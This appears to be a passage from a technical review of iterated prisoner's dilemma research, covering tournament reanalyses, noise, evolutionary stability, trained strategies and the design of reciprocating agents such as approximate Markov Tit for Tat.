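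The new entrants rarely won, even though the library includes strategies that comfortably beat Tit for Tat elsewhere. Four new entrants make up only 6 per cent of a field of 67, so every program still earns nearly all its points against the 1980 programs. Knight and colleagues therefore attribute Tit for Tat's resilience to a field that suited it, and call generalising from the tournament "a mistake".

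More than three quarters of the 272 strategies in the full field are new, and the highest-ranked of the 1980 entries, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth. Strategies trained by a learning algorithm took eleven of the top fifteen places. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an earlier tournament among 176 strategies in which Tit for Tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions. However, the trained strategies had learned by playing against many of the same opponents they faced in the tournaments, so their success is weak evidence about how they would treat unfamiliar partners.

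The most successful strategies in the large field still cooperated more than average. Each of the top sixteen cooperated on between 70 and 82 per cent of its moves, compared with an average of about 63 per cent. They mostly cooperated with each other and seem to have gained their extra points by exploiting weaker programs.

In 2012 Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament that pitted extortionate strategies, which take the larger share of the gains, and their relatives against a small set of better-known strategies. When Knight and colleagues added all of these strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, ZD-GTFT-2, a generous relative of the extortionate strategies, won. It accepts the larger share of the losses, so in a long game it falls short of 3 points a round by twice as much as its partner does. Borufsen's program came second, Generous Tit for Tat third and Tit for Tat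 fourth. The other relatives of extortion were scattered through the ranking.

All these tournaments used strategies that somebody chose to write or train. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead entered every strategy of a given type. There are 32 deterministic strategies with a one-round memory, counting both possible opening moves, and only eight of them are nice. Always Defect won a tournament among the 32. Mathieu and Delahaye then let each strategy's numbers grow or shrink with its score, as Axelrod had done in his ecological simulation. Always Defect lost its lead once the strategies it exploited had died out, while Grim Trigger, Tit for Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift did well. Whether defection or reciprocity does better among the same strategies can therefore depend on whether the losers stay in the tournament.

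### Changing the format and the payoffs

In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) objected that Tit for Tat's win also depended on how Axelrod organised the tournament. (Amnon Rapoport is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.) Using the published scores from the first tournament, they split the fifteen programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program, 42 per cent of the time, but won only 11 per cent of the tournaments. The original runner-up won 30 per cent and the original sixth-placed program won 25 per cent.

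Tit for Tat owed much of its original lead to the 597 points it scored against Downing, against which six of the other seven nice programs scored between 158 and 309. Downing usually failed to reach the final, where most of the contestants were nice and only a few points separated them. The two programs that overtook Tit for Tat defected on the last two moves, which earned them 600 points against it and left it with 595. They could do this because everyone knew that games lasted 200 moves, whereas entrants in Axelrod's second tournament did not know when a game would end. The reanalysis is good evidence that Tit for Tat's first win was fragile, but weaker evidence against reciprocity in games with no known end. It does not weaken the case for niceness, since the eight nice programs together won 99.7 per cent of the two-stage tournaments.

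Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents they outscored. Tit for Tat came last because it never outscores its opponent. The correlation between this ranking and the ranking by points was −0.10 in Axelrod's first tournament and −0.45 in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and random errors. An agent rewarded in training for beating its partner may therefore learn very different behavior from one rewarded for points.

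The payoffs matter as well. Rapoport and colleagues cite experiments in which people's rate of cooperation ranged from 27 to 77 per cent across seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The least cooperative version had T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50. They suspected that Tit for Tat would lose a tournament with even more extreme payoffs, but did not run one. It might struggle because a single successful betrayal gains so much that only a very long relationship can deter it. By the stability formulas given earlier, both thresholds for w are 49/51, or about 0.96, in the T = 50 version, compared with 1/2 and 2/3 under Axelrod's payoffs.

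### When moves go wrong

In every tournament described so far except the one in 2004, programs always made the move they had chosen. In a game with noise, each move has a small chance of being switched to its opposite. After one such error, two Tit for Tat players alternate between cooperation and defection. A second error is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or lead to mutual defection.

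Over a long enough game, two Tit for Tat players who sometimes make errors spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, where unbroken cooperation would earn 3. This average is the same however rare the errors are, though the damage takes longer to build up when they are rarer. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that Tit for Tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

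Molander proposed some unconditional generosity as a remedy, and found that it need not expose a player to exploitation. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, two players who overlook a third of defections (the limit worked out earlier) average about 2.97 points a round in the long run.

Another remedy is contrition. A contrite version of Tit for Tat accepts one round of punishment for its own slip without retaliating, as CAPRI does. Contrition repairs only an agent's own slips, whereas generosity can also repair its partner's. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the two using tournaments, ecological simulations and theory. Generosity was highly effective among players who had not adapted to noise, but among those who had, contrition restored cooperation even better and without the risk of exploitation.

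They found that Win-Stay Lose-Shift, also known as Pavlov, was "not robust". Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that it did unexpectedly well in long evolutionary simulations with mutation and selection. The two findings are compatible because the strategy recovers quickly from errors when it plays its own copy, which helps once it is common, and its weakness against constant defectors hurts it less when fewer of them remain.

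Knight and colleagues also replayed the second tournament with a 1 per cent chance of error on each move. The average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent. Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat. The new winner cooperated on 61 per cent of its moves, slightly below the average, while Tit for Tat cooperated on 70 per cent.

Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this test is harsh, because the entrants would probably have written different programs if they had known about the errors. Some of the 1980 entries still did better with noise. In the field of 272, the best of them placed fifth when 1 per cent of moves went wrong and third when 5 per cent did. Their added complexity, which had gained them little in a friendly, error-free tournament, was useful in a harder one.

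### Which properties go with a good rank

Glynatsi and colleagues looked for properties that predict a strategy's success against many different sets of opponents. They drew 11,400 random groups of 3 to 195 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library. Each group played four tournaments, for a total of 45,600: a standard one, one with errors, one in which every round had some chance of being the last, and one with both errors and an uncertain end.

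The main analysis uses far fewer of the tournaments with errors, an uncertain end or both, because it leaves out those where the chance of an error or of the game ending was above 10 per cent a round. That left 1,150 tournaments with errors, 1,134 with an uncertain end and 117 with both.

For every strategy in every tournament, they recorded how often it cooperated overall and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They also recorded whether it made random choices, how much of the history it used, whether it used the length of the game, and how closely it resembled an extortionate strategy. They then correlated these features with rank, scaled from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so a negative correlation in the table means that strategies with more of a feature tended to rank better.

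| Correlation with rank | Standard | Errors | Uncertain end | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall cooperation rate | −0.32 | +0.30 | −0.06 | +0.60 |
| p(CC) | −0.50 | −0.21 | −0.34 | +0.09 |
| p(CD) | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.46 | +0.61 |
| p(DC) | +0.13 | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.41 |
| p(DD) | +0.41 | +0.55 | +0.43 | +0.62 |

More cooperative strategies tended to rank better in standard tournaments but worse in tournaments with errors. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that errors make cooperation harder to maintain and trigger lasting retaliation from unforgiving strategies, so a cooperative player often ends up cooperating with a defector. Niceness, measured by p(CC), still correlates with better rank when there are errors, but less than half as strongly. The correlation disappears when errors are combined with an uncertain end.

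From these correlations, and from the behaviour of the tournament winners, they revised Axelrod's advice:

- Be nice when there are no errors or the games are long.
- Be quick to retaliate in short games, and generous when there are errors.
- Be a little envious.
- Be clever.
- Adapt to the environment, including the other strategies in it.

The advice to be nice in error-free games has strong support. The advice to be generous when there are errors has less, and it seems to conflict with the table, where a higher p(CD) goes with a worse rank in all four types of tournament, and more so with errors than without. It is based on the winning strategies in noisy tournaments, which often cooperated after about half of their partner's defections. A moderate amount of generosity can be best even if most of the more generous strategies in the library do badly, and a single correlation wouldn't show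 a best value in the middle of the range.

Forgiveness, meaning cooperating again after a partner has reformed, remains untested because the p(DC) figures do not separate punishment from exploitation. Separating them would require two rounds of history, which Glynatsi and colleagues did not record.

"A little envious" relies partly on the error score mentioned earlier, from Knight, Harper and colleagues' *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024). Strategies with low scores ranked better. A low score means that a strategy is close to the mathematical family that includes the extortioners, but Tit for Tat also belongs to that family and is not envious, so a low score need not indicate extortion. Glynatsi and colleagues found that fully extortionate strategies did not reach the top ranks, probably because they try to exploit everyone,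 including partners who will not put up with it.

The main evidence for cleverness is that trained strategies took ten of the top fifteen places in the standard tournaments. How much of the game a strategy remembered correlated only weakly with its rank (−0.10). No strategy ranked first in all four types of tournament, and the only one to place in the top fifteen in all four was a trained strategy whose training had included errors.

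The advice to adapt comes from the finding that winners usually cooperated about as often as the average strategy in their tournament. That average is hard to use as a target. In the field of 272 strategies, the winner cooperated on 76 per cent of its moves, while the average was 63 per cent. An agent's cooperation rate also depends on its partners. Tit for Tat, for example, cooperates more with cooperative partners even though its policy stays the same.

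More generally, these are correlations across a library of strategies that volunteers assembled, and they do not show what changing one property of an agent would do. The trained strategies, for instance, share many features, some of which may contribute nothing to their success. A different mix of strategies could also produce different correlations. Axelrod's revision of Downing, which changed only its initial assumption about its partners, comes closer to an experiment, though it involved one program in one field of opponents.

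### Why no strategy is permanently stable

The objections about opponents, formats, payoffs and errors mainly concern robustness, or how well a strategy scores against a variety of other strategies. Other results concern stability, or whether a strategy can resist invasion by new strategies once everybody uses it.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no deterministic strategy passes a stricter test than Axelrod's collective stability. Under this test, selection must also remove newcomers who only tie with the natives.

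Suppose everyone plays Tit for Tat and a few players switch to Tit for Two Tats. Everyone still cooperates, so the two strategies earn the same. Then a few players arrive who use Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. Tit for Tat falls into alternating retaliation with them and, at w = 0.9, earns 23.7 points from the relationship. Tit for Two Tats does not retaliate against the first defection, so both players cooperate from the second round onward and it earns 27. It therefore gains on Tit for Tat as long as mutation keeps supplying suspicious players. Any deterministic strategy faces the same difficulty, because another one can behave identically in ordinary play and respond better to some rare third type.

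García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a stronger result from their earlier work, that for any strategy, some sequence of newcomers can overturn it. The drift toward unconditional cooperation described earlier is one way this can happen to Tit for Tat. At w = 0.9, Always Defect gets 14 points from a Tit for Tat player and 50 from an unconditional cooperator, while players of those two strategies get 30 from one another. Defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed four ninths of the population.

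Cooperation can also return to a population of defectors. Suspicious Tit for Tat always defects against defectors, so it can drift into their population without scoring lower than they do. Once it is common enough, a strategy that cooperates on its first two moves and then copies its partner can spread and establish cooperation.

García and van Veelen simulated populations of up to 1,024 players whose strategies could mutate into others of any length. The populations cycled between cooperation and defection. In their earlier simulations, more than 80 per cent of the transitions in populations of more than 500 began with a harmless new strategy that allowed another to spread. They conclude that more sophisticated strategies would not end the cycles, but that how new strategies arise can affect the amount of cooperation.

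Errors weaken the first of these results. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a deterministic strategy can be evolutionarily stable if there is always some chance of a mistake. Mistakes make every situation occur sometimes, so strategies that differ only in unusual situations no longer tie. To be stable, a strategy must be the best response to itself after every possible history. Always Defect meets this condition, but Tit for Tat does not. After a partner's slip, retaliating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while overlooking the slip earns 3 every round. Overlooking it is better whenever w is above 2/3, which is also the range in which Tit for Tat is collectively stable without errors.

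These results matter most for agents that keep learning, or for populations in which developers keep replacing old agents with new ones. Even an agent with a fixed policy can have partners whose policies drift.

### Choosing opponents for a test

Axelrod found that he could predict a program's average score in the second tournament from its scores against five of the other programs. His formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in average scores between programs. When Knight and colleagues fitted a new formula to their own runs, using the same five, it accounted for 96 per cent. Scores against a small panel of partners can therefore be used to estimate how an agent would do against a large field, so testing a learned agent would take far fewer matches. But Axelrod needed the results of the whole tournament to choose the five and work out their weights, and nobody has such results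 for partners that do not exist yet.

A different set of opponents can even reverse the ranking of two agents without changing their scores for niceness or retaliation. Suppose the opponents are a mixture of Tit for Tat players and unconditional cooperators, and the games are long. An agent playing Tit for Tat averages 3 points a round with everyone. One that always defects averages 5 with the unconditional cooperators and about 1 with the Tit for Tat players, so it scores higher overall if more than half of the opponents are unconditional cooperators.

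Researchers testing whether the four properties help an agent with unfamiliar partners should therefore use several sets of opponents and report the results for each set separately, along with its average level of cooperation, error rate and game length. They should also change one property of an agent at a time and replay the same games, since comparing ready-made agents cannot isolate the property's effect. They should record how often the partners cooperate as well as the agent's score, because a trained strategy can rank first partly by exploiting weak partners, which its score alone would not show.

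## Agents trained against a fixed set of opponents

When an agent's training opponents never change their strategies, its task is to find whatever scores best against them. Researchers have trained agents for the repeated prisoner's dilemma this way since the 1980s. Most of the successful ones learned to cooperate first and to retaliate, but some learned to defect first, depending largely on which opponents they trained against.

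### Axelrod's genetic algorithm

In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), Axelrod used eight programs from his second tournament as training opponents. A strategy's scores against these eight closely predicted its average score across the whole field.

Each evolving strategy based its next move on the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a string of 64 letters, each C or D, gives the strategy's move after every one of them. Six more letters describe three imaginary earlier rounds, which the strategy uses to choose its first moves. The full string has 70 letters, so there are 2^70 possible strings, or about 10^21, far too many to try one by one.

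A genetic algorithm searches these strings by imitating natural selection. Axelrod started with 20 random strings and had each play 151 rounds against each of the eight programs. Strings with higher scores had more offspring. Each offspring combined parts of two parent strings, with an occasional random change. Each run lasted 50 generations, and Axelrod did 40 runs.

In most runs, the typical evolved strategy scored about as well as Tit for Tat and matched its choices 95 per cent of the time. Nearly all the evolved strategies kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation, and defected after an unprovoked defection or three rounds of mutual defection. They also kept cooperating once mutual cooperation had returned after a conflict. This is weaker than forgiveness in the sense of p(DC), because it applies only when both players are already cooperating again.

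In 11 of the 40 runs, the typical strategy scored at least 450 points, substantially more than Tit for Tat's 428. These strategies always defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, then used the partner's response to decide how to continue. They apologised to most partners that could not be exploited and settled into cooperation with them. They kept exploiting the one program of the eight that could be exploited, which gained them more than they lost by cooperating less with two of the others.

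Axelrod thought these strategies were "probably not very robust" in other environments. He also noticed that some three-round histories hardly ever occurred in training, so the letters that set a strategy's response to them had little effect on its score. A whole population could end up with the same letter because a few ancestors had it. An unfamiliar partner could easily produce one of these histories, and the agent's response would be close to arbitrary.

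### Q-learners against Tit for Tat and each other

Q-learning changes an agent's policy while it plays. The agent estimates the total reward each move will bring in each situation, giving later rewards less weight. After every round, it adjusts the estimate for the move it made, using the payoff it received and its estimate of the rewards that can follow. It usually chooses the move with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

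Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had several kinds of Q-learner play against Tit for Tat and against each other. All of them learned to play optimally against Tit for Tat. When w is above 2/3, that means cooperating in every situation, because cooperating after Tit for Tat defects earns a higher payoff than retaliating. An agent that learns this perfectly and then stops learning will cooperate unconditionally, so a partner who always defects can exploit it in every round.

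The Q-learners had more trouble with each other, because each one's partner kept changing its behavior and neither started with a policy that encouraged cooperation. Agents did best when they used longer histories, stored their estimates in lookup tables and explored for longer. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) report in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* that agents with no memory of earlier rounds always learned to defect.

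Waltman and Kaymak proved that agents without memory can learn to cooperate, depending on how they explore. They assumed that exploration is very rare and that each agent estimates a move's payoff as the last payoff it earned from that move. Two agents can then leave mutual defection only if both try cooperating at once, whereas a single defection is enough to end mutual cooperation. Agents that explore every move equally often therefore end up defecting. Agents that explore a move less often the lower its estimated payoff end up cooperating when R − P is greater than 2(P − S). With Axelrod's payoffs, both sides of this inequality equal 2, and the proof implies mutual cooperation about a third of the time.

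*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) shows that, under broad conditions, Q-learners with memory that play each other learn Win-Stay Lose-Shift instead of Always Defect. The same learning method can therefore produce an agent that always cooperates, one that always defects or one that plays Win-Stay Lose-Shift, depending on its training partner and settings.

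### Training against a large library

Marc Harper and colleagues trained the strategies in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* against a much more varied set of opponents, the Axelrod-Python library. They used several kinds of strategy:

- **Lookup tables** give a move for each combination of the partner's first two moves, its last two moves and the agent's own last two moves, for a total of 64 entries. In a variant called Gambler, each entry is a probability of cooperating.
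- **Finite-state machines** have a fixed number of internal states, such as 16. The current state and the partner's last move determine the agent's next move and next state.
- **Hidden Markov models** also have internal states, but choose moves and new states at random with learned probabilities.
- **Neural networks** calculate a move from 17 inputs, such as the partner's first move and how often it has defected. A single layer of five units was enough to do well.

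An evolutionary algorithm much like Axelrod's trained most of these strategies. By default, it ran for 500 generations with 40 candidates, keeping the best ten each time. The goal was usually the highest average payoff against the training opponents. The Gamblers were trained with a particle swarm algorithm, which also searches by testing many candidates at once. Training fixed each strategy's rules, so a finished strategy could respond to a partner's moves but could not learn new responses.

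The trained strategies took the top eleven places in a tournament among 176 strategies. Matches lasted 200 rounds, but the strategies were not given this number. The winner, a lookup table called EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, averaged 2.955 points a round, and the best strategy designed by a person, DBS, averaged 2.857. In individual matches, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 outscored only about 48 of its 175 opponents, while Always Defect outscored about 162 but did not come near the top in points. Trained strategies also did well in the 272-strategy field described earlier.

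When each move had a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, DBS, a strategy designed to handle errors, won three quarters of the tournaments. Two strategies trained with errors came next, and EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 dropped out of the top fifteen. One likely reason for the drop is that its table uses the partner's first two moves throughout the match. There is almost a 10 per cent chance that an error changes at least one of those moves, and if that happens, the agent consults the wrong part of its table for the rest of the match.

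### How the winners behave

Harper and colleagues found that the best strategies in the error-free tournament never defected first but retaliated quickly. They suggest that harsh opponents in the training set may have discouraged exploitation. Over 200 rounds, an agent that defects in the opening round against Grim Trigger can earn at most 204 points, instead of the 600 it would get by cooperating throughout. Against an unconditional cooperator, it can earn 1,000 by always defecting, which is 400 more than it would get by cooperating. An agent that cannot tell these two opponents apart in advance therefore gains by defecting in the opening round only if unconditional cooperators are at least about as common as Grim Triggers. Learned niceness may thus reflect how many training opponents punished defection severely.

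Glynatsi and colleagues give detailed figures for one sample tournament. The table shows four trained strategies and their partners' average scores, calculated from how often each outcome occurred. All four strategies cooperated on the first move.

| Strategy | p(CC) | p(CD) | p(DC) | p(DD) | Own score | Partners' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 0.836 | 0.481 | 0.568 | 0.800 | 2.97 | 2.35 |
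| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | 0.985 | 0.571 | 0.392 | 0.070 | 2.88 | 2.30 |
| PSO Gambler 1_1_1 | 1 | 0.283 | 0 | 0.136 | 2.87 | 2.29 |
| PSO Gambler Mem1 | 1 | 0.510 | 0 | 0.122 | 2.86 | 2.35 |

The finding that EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 never defects first is consistent with its cooperating after only 83.6 per cent of mutually cooperative rounds, because that figure includes rounds that came after an earlier defection by the partner. The strategy's table uses the partner's first two moves, so the strategy can respond differently to mutual cooperation if the partner began by defecting. An agent that remembers more than one round can therefore have a p(CC) below 1 and still be nice. A test of niceness should count only the rounds before either player has defected. Including later rounds also affects the correlations between p(CC) and rank reported earlier.

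The four strategies differ most in forgiveness. PSO Gambler Mem1, which remembers only the last round, is nice and fairly generous, but it never returns to cooperation after defecting on a cooperator. Suppose a partner defects once by accident and then cooperates for the rest of the match. There is nearly a 50 per cent chance that PSO Gambler Mem1 retaliates, earns 5 points and keeps defecting, so the partner gets nothing for the rest of the match. Otherwise it overlooks the defection, and the two cooperate until the end.

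All four strategies outscored their partners. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 defected on a cooperating partner in 18.9 per cent of rounds, while its partners did the same to it in 6.6 per cent. If it never defects first, it must have gained this advantage from partners that had defected earlier in the match.

Clarity is harder to judge because these tournaments did not measure how well a partner could predict the agent's responses. A partner that looked only at the last round would struggle to predict EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, which can respond differently to the same last-round outcome depending on how the match began.

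### Recognising copies by their opening moves

Training for a different goal produced very different behaviour. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) trained three finite-state machines to take over a population. They used a Moran process. In each round, every player plays every other, one player reproduces with a probability proportional to its score, and its offspring replaces a player chosen at random. The rounds continue until all players have the same strategy. In each training population, half the players started with the candidate strategy and half with the strategy of one of 150 opponents.

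In training, two of the machines developed handshakes that nobody had programmed, sequences of opening moves by which they recognise their own copies. TF1 plays C, C, D and then cooperates if its partner has done the same. TF2 opens with C, D and plays C, D, D against its own copy before cooperating. Both defect against nearly all other opponents.

The handshake barely lowers the scores of two TF1 players who meet. They defect together in the third round and cooperate in the other 199 rounds of a 200-round match, so each earns 598 points instead of 600. A simplified example shows why they can gain by defecting on outsiders. Suppose a population has eleven players who use this handshake and one Tit for Tat player, and the eleven keep defecting on anyone who fails the handshake.

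| | Score against a handshake player | Score against Tit for Tat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each handshake player | 598, from each of 10 | 208 | 6,188 |
| The Tit for Tat player | 203, from each of 11 | none | 2,233 |

If everyone always cooperated, each player would get 6,600 points. When the handshake players refuse to cooperate with the outsider, each of them loses about 6 per cent of that total, while the outsider loses about 66 per cent. The handshake players benefit because reproduction depends on relative scores. Their own loss is small because they earn most of their points from each other.

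The advantage disappears when the handshake player is the newcomer. One such player among eleven Tit for Tat players would earn 2,288 points, while each of the others would earn 6,203. In simulated populations of 14, TF1 and TF2 ranked second and third out of 164 strategies at resisting a single invader, but only 46th and 30th at invading. The best invader was a finite-state machine trained for average payoff, and the top invaders in larger populations were generally nice.

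Knight and colleagues conclude that the training goal caused the handshakes, because the finite-state machines trained for payoff did not seem to have them. But TF3, the third machine trained to take over populations, had no handshake and could cooperate with any cooperative partner. It was trained with a 1 per cent chance of error, which might have made a handshake less reliable, but it also had fewer internal states and its training used a smaller population. We can't tell from one machine which of these differences mattered.

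Another strategy with a one-round memory was trained to maximise its lead over its opponent. It cooperated with probability 0.946 after a round in which both players cooperated, written p(CC), and always defected after any other outcome. Two copies that had begun to cooperate would therefore continue for only about ten rounds on average, then never cooperate again. PSO Gambler Mem1 also has a one-round memory, but training it to maximise its own payoff gave it a p(CC) of 1.

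An agent's behaviour in self-play does not reliably predict how it will treat others. TF1 cooperates with its copy in 99.5 per cent of rounds over a 200-round match, but it defects against almost every other opponent. It is not nice in Axelrod's sense, because it defects on its third move even if its partner has always cooperated. Its opening moves are a clear signal only to a partner that knows the handshake.

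### From winning tournaments to cooperating with newcomers

A tournament win alone is weak evidence that an agent will cooperate with newcomers, because the winners earned part of their scores by exploiting partners. Niceness is better evidence, at least when the newcomers are also nice. Without errors, two nice players cooperate in every round, so a nice agent sees the same history with an unfamiliar nice partner as with a familiar one, and responds the same way.

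This guarantee holds only until either player defects. An unfamiliar partner that makes an error, tests the agent or apologises in an unusual way can create a history that rarely or never occurred in the agent's training. PSO Gambler Mem1, for example, is nice, but a partner who defects once by mistake can do badly against it.

Harper and colleagues provide only a limited test with new opponents. They trained most of their strategies on an earlier version of the library, which lacked DBS and several other strategies in the final tournament. The trained strategies still won, but they faced mostly familiar opponents, and the published rankings do not give separate scores against the new ones. Glynatsi and colleagues varied the mix of opponents by using random groups of strategies, but they expected the trained strategies to do well because those strategies had already faced many of the opponents.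 They also found that winners of older tournaments no longer ranked among the best in larger fields, and suggest that this may be because those winners were trained or tested against too narrow a range of opponents.

A better experiment would train new agents on only part of the library, then measure their scores and how often mutual cooperation occurs with the missing strategies. It would have to leave out whole families of strategies, because the library contains many near-copies, including five versions of Generous Tit for Tat. Knight and colleagues report that training usually takes no more than a few hours on an ordinary computer, so researchers could repeat the experiment with many different groups left out.

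Even that experiment would test the agents only against unfamiliar strategies in long matches. These agents also cooperate first in single-round matches with strangers, but they learned to do so in matches long enough for partners to reward or punish the first move. Agents trained on random encounters have no such reason to cooperate.

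## Agents designed to meet Axelrod's criteria

The agents in the previous section learned to maximise a score, and researchers then checked how nice or retaliatory they had become. In 2017 Lerer and Peysakhovich instead took Axelrod's criteria as design goals and built an agent, approximate Markov Tit for Tat, to meet them. It trains against copies of itself, then plays a single game with an unknown partner. The game lasts hundreds of steps, so the agent has time to retaliate and forgive even if the two never meet again.

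### Games without a move labelled "defect"

In the prisoner's dilemma, Tit for Tat only has to copy one of two moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted an agent for games where cooperation takes a sequence of moves. In their game Coins, a red player and a blue player walk around a 5 × 5 grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Their combined score is highest if each takes only its own colour, but each has an incentive to take every coin. A single step is neither cooperation nor defection in itself, so an agent can't play Tit for Tat by copying its partner's last move.

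Ordinary self-play did not produce a reciprocating agent even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents with a one-round memory, which could have learned Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger or Win-Stay Lose-Shift. The agents learned to cooperate reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move in every round, so the game was no longer a dilemma. The researchers therefore programmed the rules for retaliation and forgiveness themselves, and used learning only to work out how to cooperate and defect in a particular game.

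### How the agent works

The agent learns two policies by self-play. Each copy is rewarded for the sum of both players' points when learning the cooperative policy, and for only its own points when learning the selfish one. In Coins, the cooperative copies learned to leave each other's coins alone, while the selfish copies learned to take every coin.

When the agent meets a partner, it proceeds as follows:

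1. It begins with the cooperative policy.
2. After each step, it compares the partner's move with the one the cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place. If they differ, it simulates the game many times from each of the two moves, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average total is its estimate of what the partner gained by departing from cooperation.
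3. It adds this gain to a running total, the partner's debit.
4. Once the debit passes a threshold, it uses more simulations to find a number of steps, k, for which selfish play would cost the partner more than α times the debit. The designer sets α to a number greater than 1.
5. It plays the selfish policy for k steps, clears the debit and goes back to cooperating.

A higher threshold reduces the chance that the agent punishes a partner because its estimates are wrong, but it also lets the partner cheat more without punishment. A higher α deters cheating more strongly but makes mistaken punishments more harmful.

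The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why the agent has to calculate k. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that Tit for Tat needs a higher w than Grim Trigger to deter defection because it punishes for exactly one round. A single defection against a cooperator gains 2 points. At w = 0.6, the defector then loses 1.92 points over two rounds of mutual defection and 2.35 over three, so deterrence takes at least three rounds. At w = 0.9, two rounds are enough.

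With k = 2, a partner who always defects would earn 5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1 and so on, averaging 2.33 points a round while the agent averages 0.67. The averages are the same when such a partner plays against Generous Tit for Tat. The partner can repeat this indefinitely because the agent returns to cooperation after k steps whatever the partner has done, whereas Tit for Tat waits for the partner to cooperate first. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment as a possible remedy.

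### What the theorem guarantees

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, under certain conditions, a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent is cooperating. Let d* be the most that the partner could ever gain from a single departure from cooperation. The main condition is that, in every situation the game can reach,

(partner's future total if both cooperate) − (partner's future total if both play selfishly) > d*/w.

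In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the left side is 2/(1 − w) and d* is 2, so the condition holds when w is above 1/2. Grim Trigger deters defection above the same threshold. By calculating k, the agent can therefore deter as many partners as permanent retaliation would, while still forgiving them.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows both policies and their values exactly, and that selfish play is the partner's best reply during a punishment of any length. A more important assumption for unfamiliar partners is that different ways of cooperating are interchangeable, so that two players who cooperate in different ways still achieve the best total, divided in the same way. Two agents that meet all these assumptions cooperate forever if there are no errors.

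### Three measures and two games

To test the agent, Lerer and Peysakhovich defined three measures for a strategy X:

- **SelfMatch** is X's score against another player using X.
- **Safety** is X's score against a selfish player, minus what a selfish player scores against another selfish player. A large negative number means that X is easy to exploit.
- **IncentC** is what a cooperative partner scores against X, minus what a selfish partner scores against X. A positive number means that X makes cooperation pay.

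These are measures of outcomes, and they do not correspond one to one with Axelrod's properties. In an error-free prisoner's dilemma, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger both get 3, 0 and 2 points a round on the three measures, although only Tit for Tat is forgiving. (Always Cooperate gets 3, −1 and −2.)

The second test game was a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2. The players get the best joint result by hitting the ball gently back and forth without scoring. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a version of Grim Trigger that switches permanently to the selfish policy the first time its partner makes a move the cooperative policy would not have made.

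| Strategy | Coins: SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC | Pong: SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Selfish policy | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| Approximate Markov Tit for Tat | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Grim Trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

In Coins, the agent did nearly as well with a copy of itself as two unconditional cooperators did together. A cooperative partner earned 65 points against it and a selfish partner earned 32, a difference that gives the agent an IncentC of 33. The selfish partner still did better than it would have against another selfish player, where it would have earned only 2 points. The agent lost 14 points in its games with the selfish partner.

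The Pong results are less certain. The summary gives a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5, but the full table of scores implies −4 and 0. The same researchers reused the trained Pong policies in a later paper and reported −5.2 and 2.6. By all these figures, the agent is much harder to exploit than an unconditional cooperator, but it is unclear whether it gave its Pong partners any reason to cooperate.

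### Judging moves by their effects

Grim Trigger earned no more with its own copy than two selfish players did, because it treated harmless moves as defection. Suppose a player's coin is two squares up and one to the left. The player can take those three steps in any order without harming its partner. Grim Trigger treats every order but the one it expected as defection, so cooperation ends almost at once. Approximate Markov Tit for Tat estimates how much the partner gained from the unexpected step. Here the gain is about zero, so it keeps cooperating.

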